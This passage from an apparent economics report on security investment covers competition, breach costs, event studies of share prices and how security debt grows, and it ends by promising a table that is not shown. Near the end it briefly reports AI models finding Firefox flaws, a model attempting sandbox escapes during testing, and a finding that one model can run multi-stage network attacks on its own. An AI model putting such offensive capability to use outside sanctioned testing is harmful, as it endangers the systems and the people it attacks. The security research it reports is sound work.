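de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, asked directly whether rivalry makes firms safer. In their model two firms sell competing products, and attackers prefer the firm with more customers. Some customers can see how secure each firm is and others ignore the risk. Security both blocks attacks and discourages them. If a firm with a given number of customers halves the chance that an attack will succeed, it cuts the number of successful attacks by three-quarters, because it also halves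 the number of attackers who think it worth trying.

Whether two competing firms spend too little on security depends on how they make money. Firms that charge for their products always spend too little. A bigger firm attracts more attackers, so a price cut that brings in new customers also makes the product riskier for everyone who buys it. This discourages price cuts, which benefits both firms. Better security would remove that discouragement and lead to fiercer price competition, so both firms underinvest in it.

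Firms funded by advertising have no price to cut, so better security wins them users from a rival. If enough users are well informed, or each brings in enough advertising revenue, these firms may even spend more on security than is good for society. The claim that markets neglect security is therefore too broad, and fits a paid product with poorly informed customers much better than a free product that experts compare in public.

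Jo's study of web browsers, which are free, tests part of this. Jo first modelled firms that compete only on security and have some users who will never switch. A monopolist in that model spends nothing, because security would win it no new users. Spending per firm is highest with two firms and falls as more enter, since each has a smaller share to gain. Firms also choose less security when some users are loyal. If half of all users would never switch, each firm's level of security is about 29% lower than if every user were willing to switch, which supports Anderson's point about switching costs.

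Jo examined 586 browser flaws that vendors had patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, but a very dominant vendor patched more slowly. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared vendors that shared the same flaw, and de Cornière and Taylor read its results as showing that competition speeds up patches. The two studies may not conflict, since Jo counted rivals within one market and the earlier study covered many kinds of software. Both measure how quickly vendors repair a known flaw, which is weak evidence of how much security work a firm put off before launch.

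### Harm to outsiders

Even customers who could judge security perfectly would have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Anderson cites Hal Varian's example of attacks that use thousands of hijacked home computers to overwhelm a website. People might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon.

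Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added external losses to the Gordon-Loeb model in 2015. They found that when a firm counts these losses as well as its own, its optimal security spending rises by no more than 37% of the expected external loss. This result applies the original model's 37% cap to external losses, so it has the same weaknesses.

The firm in the Gordon-Loeb example would lose $10 million in a breach, has a 30% chance of one if it spends nothing on security, and does best to spend $0.67 million. Suppose a breach would also do $30 million of harm to others. Counting the full $40 million of losses, the best spending is $1.67 million. The extra $1 million cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 5%, which saves outsiders $1.5 million on average and the firm $0.5 million. The combined saving of $2 million justifies the extra spending, but the firm would recover only half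 of the extra $1 million, so it doesn't spend it.

Making a firm bear only part of the external harm can raise its security spending substantially. If the firm had to pay for $10 million of the $30 million, it would spend $1.08 million, which closes about two-fifths of the gap. The problem is worse for very small firms. A firm with $1 million of its own to lose serves its own interests best by spending nothing on security, but if a breach would also do $3 million of harm to others, the best spending for everyone is $0.3 million.

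Competition on security can close part of this gap. When customers can judge the risk and switch to a rival, some of the harm to them becomes lost sales, which the firm takes into account. Competition doesn't protect a patient whose hospital chose the records company, or a person attacked from a hijacked computer, because neither can switch.

### Firms that depend on their partners

Sometimes the outsider is another firm that faces the same decision. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002; journal version 2003) begins with airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. The paper applies the same reasoning to computers on a shared network.

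In a simple example, two firms have connected systems, and a breach would cost either of them $10 million. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach. Protection costs $1.8 million and removes that risk, but not the risk of a breach through the partner's systems, which is 25% if the partner is unprotected. A second breach does no further damage.

| The partner | Expected cost to the firm if it protects itself | Expected cost if it does not | Cheaper choice |
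|---|---|---|---|
| Protects itself | $1.8m | $2.0m | Protect |
| Does not | $4.3m | $4.0m | Do not protect |

If the partner is protected, spending $1.8 million on protection saves the firm an expected $2 million. If the partner is unprotected, the firm has a 25% chance of being breached through the partner whatever it does, and its own protection would be wasted in those cases. Protection then saves only an expected $1.5 million, less than it costs. Both firms protecting and neither protecting are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its decision alone. Each firm's expected cost is $1.8 million if both protect and $4 million if neither does.

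In their version for computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that the risk from a partner is no greater than the direct risk. Lowering the partner risk from 25% to 20% makes protection worth $1.6 million when the partner is unprotected, so both outcomes remain stable. Protection is worth less to a firm with more unprotected partners. At a partner risk of 25%, it is worth $1.13 million with two and about $0.11 million with ten. Airlines face a milder version of the problem because a bomb explodes only once, while a virus can infect every machine it reaches.

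In the airline and computer cases, a firm that protects itself gives its partners more reason to do the same. Anderson and Moore instead conclude from this work that one party's precautions may discourage others from taking their own. That is true of vaccination, where people can rely on their neighbours' immunity.

The remedy depends on what protection costs. At $1.8 million, each firm needs only to be confident that the other will protect itself, so a trade association might be enough. At $2.5 million, neither firm would protect itself even if the other did, although both would be better off if both did. They would then need an enforceable measure, such as a fine or a liability rule. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) worked out when, among firms that differ from one another, a change by some tips the rest from one outcome to the other.

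Competition on security can itself tip other firms into investing. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines with good screening could publicly refuse to take passengers and bags from airlines without it. A large company can similarly refuse to connect its systems to a careless supplier. Start-ups are more likely to face this pressure than to apply it, and how much they face depends on whether they have large customers.

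### Firms that cannot pay

The natural remedy for losses a firm causes others is to make it pay for them, but a firm can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this limit affects the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so they take no more care than if the harm had been $30,000. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and care rises with assets.

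Suppose a court would hold the firm in the Gordon-Loeb example liable for all $30 million of harm to others, on top of its own $10 million loss. If the firm has only $10 million in assets, its own loss already wipes it out, so the liability doesn't change its spending on security, which stays at $0.67 million. With $20 million in assets, it would spend $1.08 million, still well short of the $1.67 million that would be best for everyone.

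A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, works better here. If the law defines proper care as spending $1.67 million, the firm with $20 million will comply, because that removes the whole threat of liability. The firm with $10 million will still prefer to spend less and risk liability. Shavell modelled care as effort rather than money, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this choice affects the comparison between the two rules. Security does cost money, but in this example the negligence rule still works better when the security budget comes out of the firm's assets.

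Shavell found that poor firms will not solve the problem by buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government could make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold minimum assets, but *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such rules may keep out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance also tends to improve care only when the insurer can observe the firm's precautions, and the lemons problem suggests that outsiders find security hard to observe.

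A firm that competes on security can lose more than its cash in a breach, because its reputation is also an asset and may be worth far more. A start-up with $2 million in cash and a valuation of $200 million has a great deal to lose if customers would leave after a breach, although loss records are needed to show how often they do. The incentive to invest in security is weakest in a firm that is running out of money, because its reputation is worth little by then, even though it may still hold as many customer records as ever.

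## What breaches cost the firms that suffer them: loss records and share prices

Loss databases and share prices are both evidence of how much a breach costs a firm and how often its customers leave. The databases record what breached firms paid, and share prices show how much investors lowered their valuation of a firm when the breach became public.

### The typical breach

The best-known study of loss records is *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), by Sasha Romanosky of RAND, an American research organisation. Romanosky analysed about 12,000 incidents from Advisen, a company that collects reports of corporate losses and sells them to insurers. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) put the cost of a typical breach at about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents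 cost less than 0.4% of a firm's annual revenue. In a passage that OODA Loop reprinted, Romanosky noted that firms lose far more to fraud, theft, corruption and bad debt, and suggested that they may already be buying the amount of security that is best for them.

These figures cover only the 921 of Advisen's 12,000 incidents (7.6%) that had a known cost, as the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, noted in *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020). The median cost of those incidents was $250,000. The widely quoted figure of under $200,000 fits the 602 data breaches among them, which had a median of $170,000, while privacy violations had a median of $1.34 million. Advisen could record a cost only if the firm disclosed it or someone filed a claim, and most of the amounts were the firms' own estimates rather than totals from invoices.

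A larger firm's loss as a share of revenue is a poor guide to a young firm's. A loss of $200,000 is 0.4% of revenue for a firm that sells $50 million a year, but 10% for one that sells $2 million. Breaches do tend to cost smaller firms less, but *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2022) found that the cost rises only about 0.2% with each 1% of additional revenue. If that holds for very small firms, and a breach costs the larger firm $200,000, the smaller one should expect to lose about $105,000, or 5% of its revenue.

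The typical loss has probably risen since 2016, though newer sources differ on how much. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), an analysis of publicly reported incidents, reports a 15-fold rise in the median, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. A change in data or method may explain part of that rise, since the median in Cyentia's *IRIS 2022* (2022) was only $266,000. *IRIS 2025* also reports that the yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with revenue below $1 billion. In RSM's *The cost of a data breach*, which summarises over 10,300 insurance claims from 2021 to 2025, even the most expensive industry, financial services, averaged only $519,000 per incident. Incidents that become public tend to be large, whereas insurers also see many small ones. A start-up probably has more in common with the insurance claimants, most of whom are small.

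### Why the average misleads

Losses from breaches are extremely uneven in all the sources that CISA compared. The last two rows give figures from NetDiligence, which compiles insurance claims.

| Data | Incidents with a known cost | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky (2016), all incidents | 921 | $250,000 | $7.84m | $750m |
| Romanosky (2016), data breaches | 602 | $170,000 | $5.87m | $572m |
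| Cyentia (2020), newer Advisen data | 1,900 | $196,000 | $19.1m | over $1bn |
| NetDiligence (2019), small and mid-sized firms | 2,003 | $48,000 | $178,000 | $20m |
| NetDiligence (2019), large firms | 78 | $1m | $5.55m | $80m |

In Cyentia's 2020 data, 90% of breaches cost less than the average. One case can move the average a long way. After attackers stole personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, the government signed contracts worth $756 million to monitor the victims' credit. Advisen's original loss figure for the breach left out these contracts. CISA found that correcting the entry raised the average loss for government bodies from about $2 million to more than $7 million but hardly changed the median.

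An insurer that covers thousands of firms needs the average loss per breach, because its yearly bill will be close to that average times the number of breaches. A single firm will have one breach or none over several years, and will almost certainly not pay close to the average. The median is still the wrong figure for its budget, because it doesn't reflect the size of rare disasters. The Gordon-Loeb model uses expected loss, an average that includes them.

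Suppose that of every hundred breaches, 90 cost $200,000, nine cost $5 million and one costs $700 million. The median is $200,000 and the mean is $7.6 million. A firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million, so its average loss per breach is $730,000, nearly four times the median but less than a tenth of the mean. The other $690 million of the worst breach falls on those the bankrupt firm can't pay.

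Such disasters do reach small firms. The 103 extreme losses studied in Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2020 Xtreme* (2020) had a median cost of $47 million, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that costs ranged from 0.1% of a victim's annual revenue to almost 100 times its annual revenue. One malware campaign, NotPetya, accounted for nearly a fifth of the total. NetDiligence (2015) made a similar objection to Romanosky's conclusion. Among organisations with revenue between $300 million and $2 billion, the median breach cost $154,000, but the largest cost just under $5 million, which NetDiligence thought enough to cripple a small company. A loss of that size would hardly cripple a company with $300 million in revenue, but it could close most start-ups.

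### The figures that vendors publish

Managers are more likely to have seen a much larger number from the yearly series that includes IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The Ponemon Institute did the research for that series for many years. Insurance Journal (2016) compared Romanosky's $200,000 with Ponemon's 2014 estimate of $3.5 million per breach, based on 314 companies in ten countries. By 2019 the American figure was $8.19 million, based on 64 companies.

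CISA's comparison shows why these numbers are so high. They are means, and Ponemon gave no median or maximum to show how uneven the losses were. They also include lost business, such as customers who leave and damage to goodwill. Without it, Ponemon's American average for 2017 falls from $7.35 million to $3.32 million. Lost business is a real cost that Romanosky's data mostly omit, but firms have to estimate it because they aren't billed for it. The 64 companies are also not a random sample of breached firms.

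IBM also sells security products, and its 2025 report follows the cost figures with sections on security AI, security investment and ways to reduce the cost of a breach. CISA warned that security vendors tend to overstate the problems their products address, and that their estimates need more transparency. IBM's figures may still be about right for a large American company with a serious breach, since NetDiligence's mean for large firms is of the same order of magnitude, but it would be a mistake to apply them to a firm with twenty employees.

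Multiplying the number of stolen records by a fixed cost, such as the $248 in Wysopal's 2011 model of security debt, also overstates the loss from a large breach, because some costs, such as hiring investigators, rise much more slowly than the number of records. At $150 a record, the theft of 10 million records would cost $1.5 billion, twice the largest loss of any kind in Romanosky's sample.

### How share prices measure a loss

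Loss records miss customers who quietly leave, but investors try to allow for them. An event study uses this to estimate the full cost of a breach to a firm's owners. The researcher first measures how a firm's shares usually move with the market:

R = α + βM

Here R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, and α and β are estimated from days without the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return the equation predicts. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market falls 0.5% on the day a breach becomes public. The equation predicts a fall of 0.6%, so if the shares fall 2%, the abnormal return is −1.4%.

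Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, because news can leak early or take time to affect the price. They then average the totals over many breaches so that unrelated news about individual firms tends to cancel out. The method depends on knowing the date the news became public, and it assumes that investors judge the damage sensibly within days.

### Which breaches move prices

The most thorough of these studies, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), covers 307 attacks on 224 American companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders stole personal information. It measures the share price reaction to 165 of them. Over the three days around the announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.84%. It was −1.09% where the attackers took financial information, such as card or social security numbers,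 and −0.23% where they did not. The −0.23% could easily be chance, and so could the three-day gap between the two groups, although Kamiya and colleagues found some evidence of a gap over five days.

A fall of 1.09% would take about $2.2 million off the value of a start-up valued at $200 million with $2 million in cash. This exceeds its cash and is far above Romanosky's median, but it is a small part of the owners' wealth. Applying the 1.09% figure to a start-up is also an extrapolation, because the companies in the sample were large. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports an average market value of about $58 billion.

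Kamiya and colleagues also argue that most of the fall in value is damage to reputation. Shareholders lost $104 billion across 75 attacks, and out-of-pocket costs explained only about 1% of the loss. That comparison exaggerates the damage because it includes only attacks after which the share price fell. Prices also fall for unrelated reasons, so this selection counts some unrelated losses as costs of the attacks. Only 21 of the 75 attacks had any figure for out-of-pocket costs, and the calculation in effect treats the rest as zero. For those 21, 93% of the loss was still unexplained, but they too were selected for falling prices.

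A newer study, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, casts doubt on whether the average effect exists. It examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022 and found an average three-day return of between −0.74% and −0.89%, similar to that of Kamiya and colleagues. The study then corrected the usual significance test for two problems. Breached firms often resemble one another, so their shares move together and provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, and prices are more volatile than usual after news of a breach. After both corrections, the average fall was no longer statistically significant.

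Data breaches were the exception, with an average return of −1.3%. These losses were as uneven as those in the loss records, with a mean of $1.9 billion and a median of $105 million. Maréchal and colleagues also single out health companies, which lost 5.2% on average, but that estimate is not statistically significant, and the average was a gain under a different estimation method.

Older studies agree on which breaches matter. Gordon and Loeb, with two colleagues, ran the first event study of security breaches in 2003 and found a clear fall in share prices only when someone had gained access to confidential data. Attacks that only took a website offline often had no effect on the price. Results conflict on the size of the effect. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) review this literature in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* and cite falls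 of up to 4.7% over three days in an early study, insignificant effects in many others, and gains in a few.

### How long the damage lasts

CISA's review of the long-run evidence concluded that share prices seem to return to their earlier level after a breach, but it listed reasons for doubt. The studies followed a few large companies and often did not compare them with similar companies that had not been breached. A breach may also be a symptom of bad management, which would lower the share price anyway.

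Maréchal and colleagues found that abnormal returns were negative for about three days after the news and then stayed near zero, so the shares stopped falling but did not recover. Studies that follow prices for a year report abnormal returns from −3.5% to −18%. These estimates are much less reliable, because a share price can easily move by 20% in a year for reasons unrelated to security. Clare and Coggeshall (2026), in *Discerning Cyber Risk*, argue that the damage lasts, but their employers, ISS-Corporate and its affiliate ISS STOXX, have a commercial interest in cyber risk.

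Company accounts provide a measure of losses that does not depend on investor sentiment. Mutallimov and colleagues matched 338 attacked American companies with similar companies in the same industry and compared their quarterly accounts from 2014 to 2025. By the third quarter after a data breach, liabilities had grown by about 13% relative to the matched companies. Assets grew too, apparently because the firms borrowed to pay for repairs and new systems, and operating income showed no lasting fall. After ransomware, which locks a company out of its own systems, borrowing hardly changed, but operating income was significantly lower three and four quarters later. Firms that defer security therefore seem to risk a larger loss of earnings from ransomware than from data breaches.

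Customers leave after some breaches. Kamiya and colleagues estimate that attacks involving financial information cut sales growth by about 3.2 percentage points a year over three years, mostly at large firms and retailers. Romanosky's 2016 paper cites a consumer survey in which 11% of customers left after a breach and 77% of respondents were very satisfied with the firm's response. Losing 11% of customers is serious, but few start-ups would delay a product launch to avoid a small chance of it.

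### Who else pays

Most of these figures cover only losses to the breached firm itself. CISA notes that incident databases normally leave out costs to consumers and the wider economy. A share price reflects harm to customers only to the extent that it costs the firm money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

There is little direct evidence on the external loss. *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* (Romanosky, 2019) cites a survey in which 13% of breach victims suffered a financial loss, and government figures showing that 12% of identity theft victims had out-of-pocket expenses. Romanosky, one of the main researchers in the field, doubts the usual view and concludes that most people suffer no concrete harm from a breach, and that nobody has yet shown how large the external loss is, or even that there is one.

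The percentages are still compatible with a large external loss. If 13% of the people in a database of 100,000 each lose $154, the total is about $2 million, the external loss in the database example at the start. Identity theft victims' expenses also exclude what others pay on their behalf. Romanosky observes that merchants, rather than cardholders, bear the risk of some fraud, so a fraud that costs the cardholder nothing may cost a shop or bank the full amount. The breached firm would bear that loss only if the shop or bank could recover the money from it.

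Others also bear part of a breached firm's loss. Insurers pay some of it, and Romanosky found that their premiums depend largely on a firm's size and industry and often little on its security, so a firm that neglects security may pay about the same premium as a careful one. IBM's 2025 report covers firms that raise their prices after a breach, which passes some of the cost to customers.

Shareholders in rival firms lose too. Kamiya and colleagues found that the share prices of a breached firm's competitors fell by an average of 0.37% over three days. If the competitors are together worth more than about 2.3 times as much as the breached firm, their combined loss exceeds its own. These losses may not reflect economic damage from the breach, since investors may have learned that the whole industry was riskier than they thought.

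In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, Schneier (2016) concluded from Romanosky's figures that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. Romanosky's data cannot show whether such spending is also too low from everyone else's point of view, because they leave out losses to others outside the firm.

### Thefts that leave no record

All of these sources cover only incidents that someone noticed and reported. CISA found no defensible way to estimate how many went unnoticed or unreported. Disclosure rules, which mostly concern personal data, affect which incidents become public.

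The evidence is weakest for the firms most likely to defer security. Start-ups are nearly absent from the share price studies because private companies have no share price. Maréchal and colleagues also dropped companies worth less than $300 million, and Kamiya and colleagues report that attacked firms were seldom short of money. The study of company accounts required at least two quarterly filings after the attack, so a company that collapsed immediately would not appear.

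Stolen trade secrets are seldom valued. Kamiya and colleagues included only thefts of personal information. Loss databases usually omit lost competitive advantage, and NetDiligence wrote in 2015 that it had only recently begun to assess the theft of intellectual property. A firm whose design has been copied still has the design and does not have to notify customers. It may lose sales years later, when a competitor sells something similar for less, and by then it may be unable to connect the lost sales to a theft.

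## Whether security debt grows with time: measurements of code and repair

Loss records show what firms pay while a weakness stays open, but a firm that waits must also pay for the repair eventually. Many software engineers believe that this cost grows fast. According to a popular rule of thumb, a fault costs 100 times as much to fix after release as at the design stage. If this were true of security work, hardly any firm could justify waiting. A firm that discounts at 25% a year and expects the repair to cost 100 times as much next year should wait only if it is about 99% sure it will go out of business before then.

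### Where "100 times" comes from

In 1976 the software engineer Barry Boehm reported that software faults cost more to fix later in a project, and he drew the pattern as a curve in his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. The data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost of fixing a fault rose about 100-fold between the requirements stage and the end of development. The curve for small projects was much flatter, but the 100-fold figure was repeated more widely. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) wrote that the highest ratio he had seen in print was 50 to 200 times, from a 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

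In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Victor Basili qualified the claim with "often" and put the ratio nearer to 5 for small, non-critical systems. A start-up's first product is usually such a system.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the citations for the claim that repair costs rise with delay and found that nearly all led to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work. One table in a NASA report listed nine sources for the rising cost, but only Boehm's book rested on real project data, and four of the others were made-up examples. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM had reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but without the raw numbers. NASA's Johnson Space Center had found a much smaller increase for some minor faults, which took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

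### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web shops and medical devices. Developers had logged their time by the minute and recorded the stages at which each fault entered and left the product. The researchers divided the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of faults removed there. The table gives the median minutes per fault.

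| Stage at which the fault arose | Earliest check | Latest stage with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 (requirements review) | 24 (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 (requirements review) | 24 (system test) |
| Design | 11 (design review) | 14 (acceptance test) |
| Coding | 10 (code review) | 16 (acceptance test) |

Only the threefold rise for planning faults was statistically significant. The times varied so much from fault to fault that a real doubling could go undetected in the other rows, but a hundredfold rise could not.

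The result is weaker evidence about security debt than it looks. The logs end before delivery and the median project lasted 61 days, so a "late" repair came weeks after the mistake, whereas a start-up that defers security work does so for years. All 171 teams also used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews that the employer of two of the researchers had developed, and their code was probably easier to change than that of a start-up in a hurry. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had found steep rises before delivery too, so a flat curve in that period counts against those studies. That is a good argument against Boehm's curve as a general law, but it doesn't show what happens to a weakness that a firm has built on for five years.

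### Mistakes that stay put and choices that spread

Menzies and colleagues suspect that the old rule still holds for a system's basic architecture, where early decisions may be too expensive to reverse. This distinction matters for security because firms put off both architectural repairs and other fixes.

If a programmer forgets to check what users type into a search box, the repair five years later is still a few lines of code, plus the time someone needs to understand them. But if a firm's first three programs log in to the database with one shared password, the repair grows as each new program copies the existing arrangement. Engineers must find and change every program to give it its own login. At two days a program, that takes six days with three programs and 80 days with forty.

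A flat network, where someone who gets into one machine can reach all the others, can be worse. Before engineers can add internal barriers, they need to know which systems have to talk to each other. Ten systems have 45 possible connections between them, and fifty have 1,225.

The database example, in which the cost of a repair doubled in two years, is therefore realistic for a design choice but too pessimistic for a coding error. If a repair costs the same whenever the firm makes it, the only drawback of waiting is the risk of a breach before the repair. So the evidence against the "100 times" rule makes it more reasonable to put off fixing coding errors, and a young firm that can afford only a little security work should focus on passwords, permissions and network layout.

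### How long known flaws stay open

The largest measurements of repair times come from Veracode, which scans other organisations' software for flaws. Its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) draws on scans of 1.6 million applications and defines security debt as known flaws that have stayed open for more than a year. It found that 82% of organisations have security debt, up from 74% in 2025 and 71% in 2024 (Veracode, 2024). About 49% of applications have it, and 60% of organisations have debt that is both severe and likely to attract attackers.

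The headline share doesn't measure how much debt each organisation has, since one with a single old flaw counts the same as one with ten thousand. It can also rise because scanners improve, which Veracode lists among the causes. Veracode sells scanning and repair tools, and the report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Its customers have at least paid for scanning, so firms that defer all security work are probably rare in the data.

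Veracode's repair times are more informative. Half of all flaws are still open after 243 days, 42% after a year, 28% after two years and 10% after five. If developers fixed old flaws as readily as new ones, a half-life of 243 days would leave 35% open after one year, 12% after two and fewer than 1% after five. Instead, they fix 58% of flaws in the first year and only a third of the remainder in the second. Perhaps the remaining flaws were always harder to fix, or perhaps the people who understood the code have moved on. The figures fit either explanation, but only the second would mean that delay itself makes repair harder.

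Flaws in third-party code, mostly open-source libraries, last longer, with a half-life of 358 days. They make up 9% of all security debt but 66% of the most dangerous debt. A firm's program often uses a library that relies on another, and updating the second may break the first. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), a summary by Veracode's data analysis partner, concludes that fixing everything a little faster probably won't close the gap.

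It makes sense for firms to carry some of this debt. Only 11.3% of the flaws are both severe and likely to be exploited, and in the Gordon-Loeb model a firm should leave many of the others unfixed. Veracode's definition also leaves out much of the security work a firm can defer, such as replacing a password that forty employees share, because its scans look for flaws in code.

### Flaws that nobody has found

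A firm can also have flaws it does not know about. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter asked whether software spoils or improves with age. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the version that introduced it.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, so old code's share of the flaws was about the same as its share of the code. Old code improved, though slowly. People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, and by the estimate of a statistical model, they had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. It took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the original flaws.

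This supports waiting only if someone keeps looking for flaws. An earlier study by Eric Rescorla found no clear decline for Windows NT, Solaris or FreeBSD, although its data on when flaws first appeared were poor. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD work to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs grew more secure, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a large study of open-source software, found no evidence that programmers were adding significantly fewer flaws. It also found that flaws in Linux and in Chromium, on which Google's Chrome browser is built, were going unrepaired for longer.

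All these studies count reported flaws, and a fall in reports can mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are searching. Ozment and Schechter said they had no way to correct for search effort. Later evidence from Firefox shows that effort can greatly affect the number of reports.

### What developers admit

Programmers often leave notes about their own shortcuts, such as a comment that they will make some code safe later. In *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024) searched 8,812 such notes from open-source projects for 288 security terms and read the 546 that matched. In 201 of these, or 2.3% of all the notes, the developer had pointed to a security weakness. The weaknesses were of 25 types, eight of which appear on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous.

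Few admissions mention security, but the other shortcuts can still be insecure. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study in which more than 55% of the admissions in code comments accompanied insecure code. The two figures measure different things, and the keyword search will have missed some admissions, but together they suggest that developers record far more shortcuts than they recognise as security problems. A manager who counts only the admissions that mention security will underestimate the debt.

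The notes can also make the debt worse. In a survey of 222 practitioners, many said they left security pointers to help colleagues find weak spots and to promote a security culture. They also recognised that attackers could read them. In an open-source project, a note that makes a flaw easier to repair makes it easier to attack as well.

Edbert, Oishwee and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Technical Debt in Security Questions on Stack Overflow*, used a language model to classify 117,233 security questions from the programmers' help site and found that 38% involved technical debt. The model scored 0.75 out of 1 when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, so the true share could be well above or below 38%. The people who asked these questions had better reputations on the site than other askers, which fits the idea that much debt is a choice by knowledgeable people. Neither study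 measured what the repairs would cost.

### Cheaper rewrites

Until recently, a firm that had chosen the wrong programming language was more or less stuck with it. For example, the developers of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, wrote it in Zig, a language in which the programmer must remember to release each piece of memory exactly once. They kept finding crashes and memory errors of a type that attackers can sometimes exploit. Rust, another language, rejects most such errors before the program can run.

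*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some writing code and others searching it for faults. The AI bill before the merge was about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, Bun's creator, thought that three engineers would have needed a year, during which they could have fixed no security flaws and added no features. The team would never have done that, so without AI it would have kept the security debt indefinitely.

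Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to the model. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the Rust version already running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Three features of the project limit what other firms can expect from it. First, Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked whatever language the program was in, and a start-up that skipped security work has probably skipped tests as well. Second, the port introduced 19 known faults and needed 11 rounds of security review after the merge, and the $165,000 does not include the later work. Third, Sumner deliberately kept the old architecture, so a port like this would also have kept a design flaw such as a shared database password. The new code even inherited an indexing error, although Rust stopped the program where the old code could have written to the wrong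 part of memory.

AI-written code also adds to the debt. In Veracode's own 2025 tests, it failed 86% of the checks for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in a visitor's browser. Models have improved since, but a team that produces several times as much code can add flaws faster even if each line is safer.

### Faster searches

AI has changed the search for flaws even more abruptly. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source projects. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in two weeks. Mozilla then built its own system around the models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout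 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, found 271 of the flaws fixed that month. The flaws found by the system included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

SecurityWeek noted that the official advisory credited only three vulnerabilities to Claude, and inferred that many of the 271 were minor. Mozilla later explained that it groups flaws found by its own staff under a few shared entries, and that it rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Even a high-severity flaw is usually not enough on its own for an attacker to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence.

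Repair did not speed up as much as discovery. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. Two start-up engineers who each fixed four flaws a week would need about a year to fix 400.

Researchers had earlier escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects, and Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case. This change blocked the AI system's many later attempts to use the same route.

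### Cheaper repair against faster attack

Attackers can use similar tools. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself. It also quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who calls the defects "finite" and thinks defenders can "finally find them all". He may be right about programs whose owners search hard and update every user quickly, but if a firm does not search for its old flaws, attackers may find them first.

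Cheaper repair and faster attacks mostly push a firm in the same direction, toward fixing things sooner. Suppose that a repair costs $100,000, a breach would cost the firm $300,000 and the firm discounts at 25% a year. The table compares what the firm saves by waiting a year with its expected loss during that year.

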